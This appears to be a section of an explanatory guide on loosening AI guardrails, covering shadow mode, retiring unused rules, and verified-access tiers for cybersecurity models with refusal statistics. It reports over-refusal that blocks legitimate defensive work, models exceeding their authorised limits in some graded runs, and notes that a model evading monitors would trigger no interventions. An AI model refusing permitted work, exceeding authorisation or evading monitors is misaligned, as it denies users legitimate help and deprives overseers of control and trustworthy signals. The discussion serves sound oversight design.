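Shadow mode is less informative when a team wants to loosen a guardrail. The team can judge a stricter version by the results of actions that the current version allowed, but the current version blocks the actions that a looser one would allow, so people have to judge them without seeing the outcome. The limited release should therefore start with actions that do little harm. The shop might first accept unrecorded promises only for refunds under $20.

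If a guardrail hasn't blocked anything for months, the danger may have disappeared, another check may be stopping it first, or the guardrail may be broken. The team can use Wu's method of disabling a rule and rerunning the failure it was meant to catch. If the failure gets through only when the rule is off, the rule still provides protection that no other check does. If another check catches the failure, the team may be able to retire the rule, perhaps still running it in shadow mode to see whether the danger returns.

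A better-behaved agent can also reduce the need for a guardrail. OpenAI hopes that future models will be so well aligned that its monitors never need to intervene. But an absence of interventions wouldn't be enough to show that OpenAI had succeeded, because a model that evaded the monitors wouldn't trigger any either.

### Different limits for verified users

A team can also loosen a guardrail for only some users. In cybersecurity, a request to test whether attackers could exploit a flaw might come from the company that owns the software or from someone who wants to break into it. Both may word the request the same way, so verifying who is asking can help the team decide whether to allow it.

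OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

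Access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities was narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". That condition has no stated error rate or minimum number of tests, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met it.

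The company introduced two Daybreak tiers in August, before Astra's release. The table gives results from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which tested how often models completed advanced cybersecurity requests.

| Access | What changes | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | All safeguards stay on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | OpenAI removes the outside checks, but the model can still refuse | 2.0% |
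| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | OpenAI uses a model trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the outside checks made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself refused nearly all the requests. Daybreak Blue may still help with code review, incident response and other defensive work, which the test doesn't measure. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the requests were legitimate, so the results can't show how many false blocks either tier removes.

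Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high risk. This may prevent abuse, but an honest researcher wrongly rated high risk would have more harmless requests blocked and would need a way to appeal. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity.

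The same false alarm can disrupt some users more than others. When the monitor for misaligned behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. In other settings, such as a developer's own software using the API, the task stops. A company that runs agents overnight through the API could lose hours of work to an alarm that a ChatGPT user could dismiss in a minute.

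There is a good case for giving more defenders access, because a false block during an attack gives the attacker more time. Many defenders have met high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A commentator quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says that the people responding to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, couldn't use frontier models during the incident.

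Restrictions may also hold back defenders more than attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report in which some researchers say that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails. This argument is strongest when those models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones. If the restricted model can do much more, wider access could also give attackers new abilities.

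OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that trusted users have found software vulnerabilities with the company's models. The European Union's cybersecurity agency used them to find four in software used by EU institutions, and fixes are available for all four. Poland's computer emergency team used them to help find six in a widely used router operating system, and the manufacturer has released fixes. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show that access can help defenders but not how often it does.

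The main risk is that a verified user may misuse the model or a thief may take over the account. Vetting makes misuse less likely, but the capabilities it unlocks can make each case more harmful. If vetting makes misuse 100 times rarer and the unlocked model makes each case 100 times more damaging, the expected harm per request stays the same.

OpenAI requires identity checks, legal attestations and monitoring, and since 1 September 2026 it has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. A hardware key makes an account harder to steal but doesn't stop its owner from misusing it. None of these measures prevents an agent from exceeding what an honest user authorised. OpenAI therefore encourages Daybreak users to use Auto-review, isolate the agent from sensitive systems, and specify which systems the agent may access.

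OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, in November 2026 with added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. By default, API requests must also come from approved networks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without safety instructions, the model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own results and have had little independent verification so far.

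The shop could apply the same principle by letting customers with several years of undisputed purchases receive refunds of up to $100 without an employee's approval. It should still require approval when the refund would go to a new card, because a thief who takes over an old account also gets its clean purchase history.
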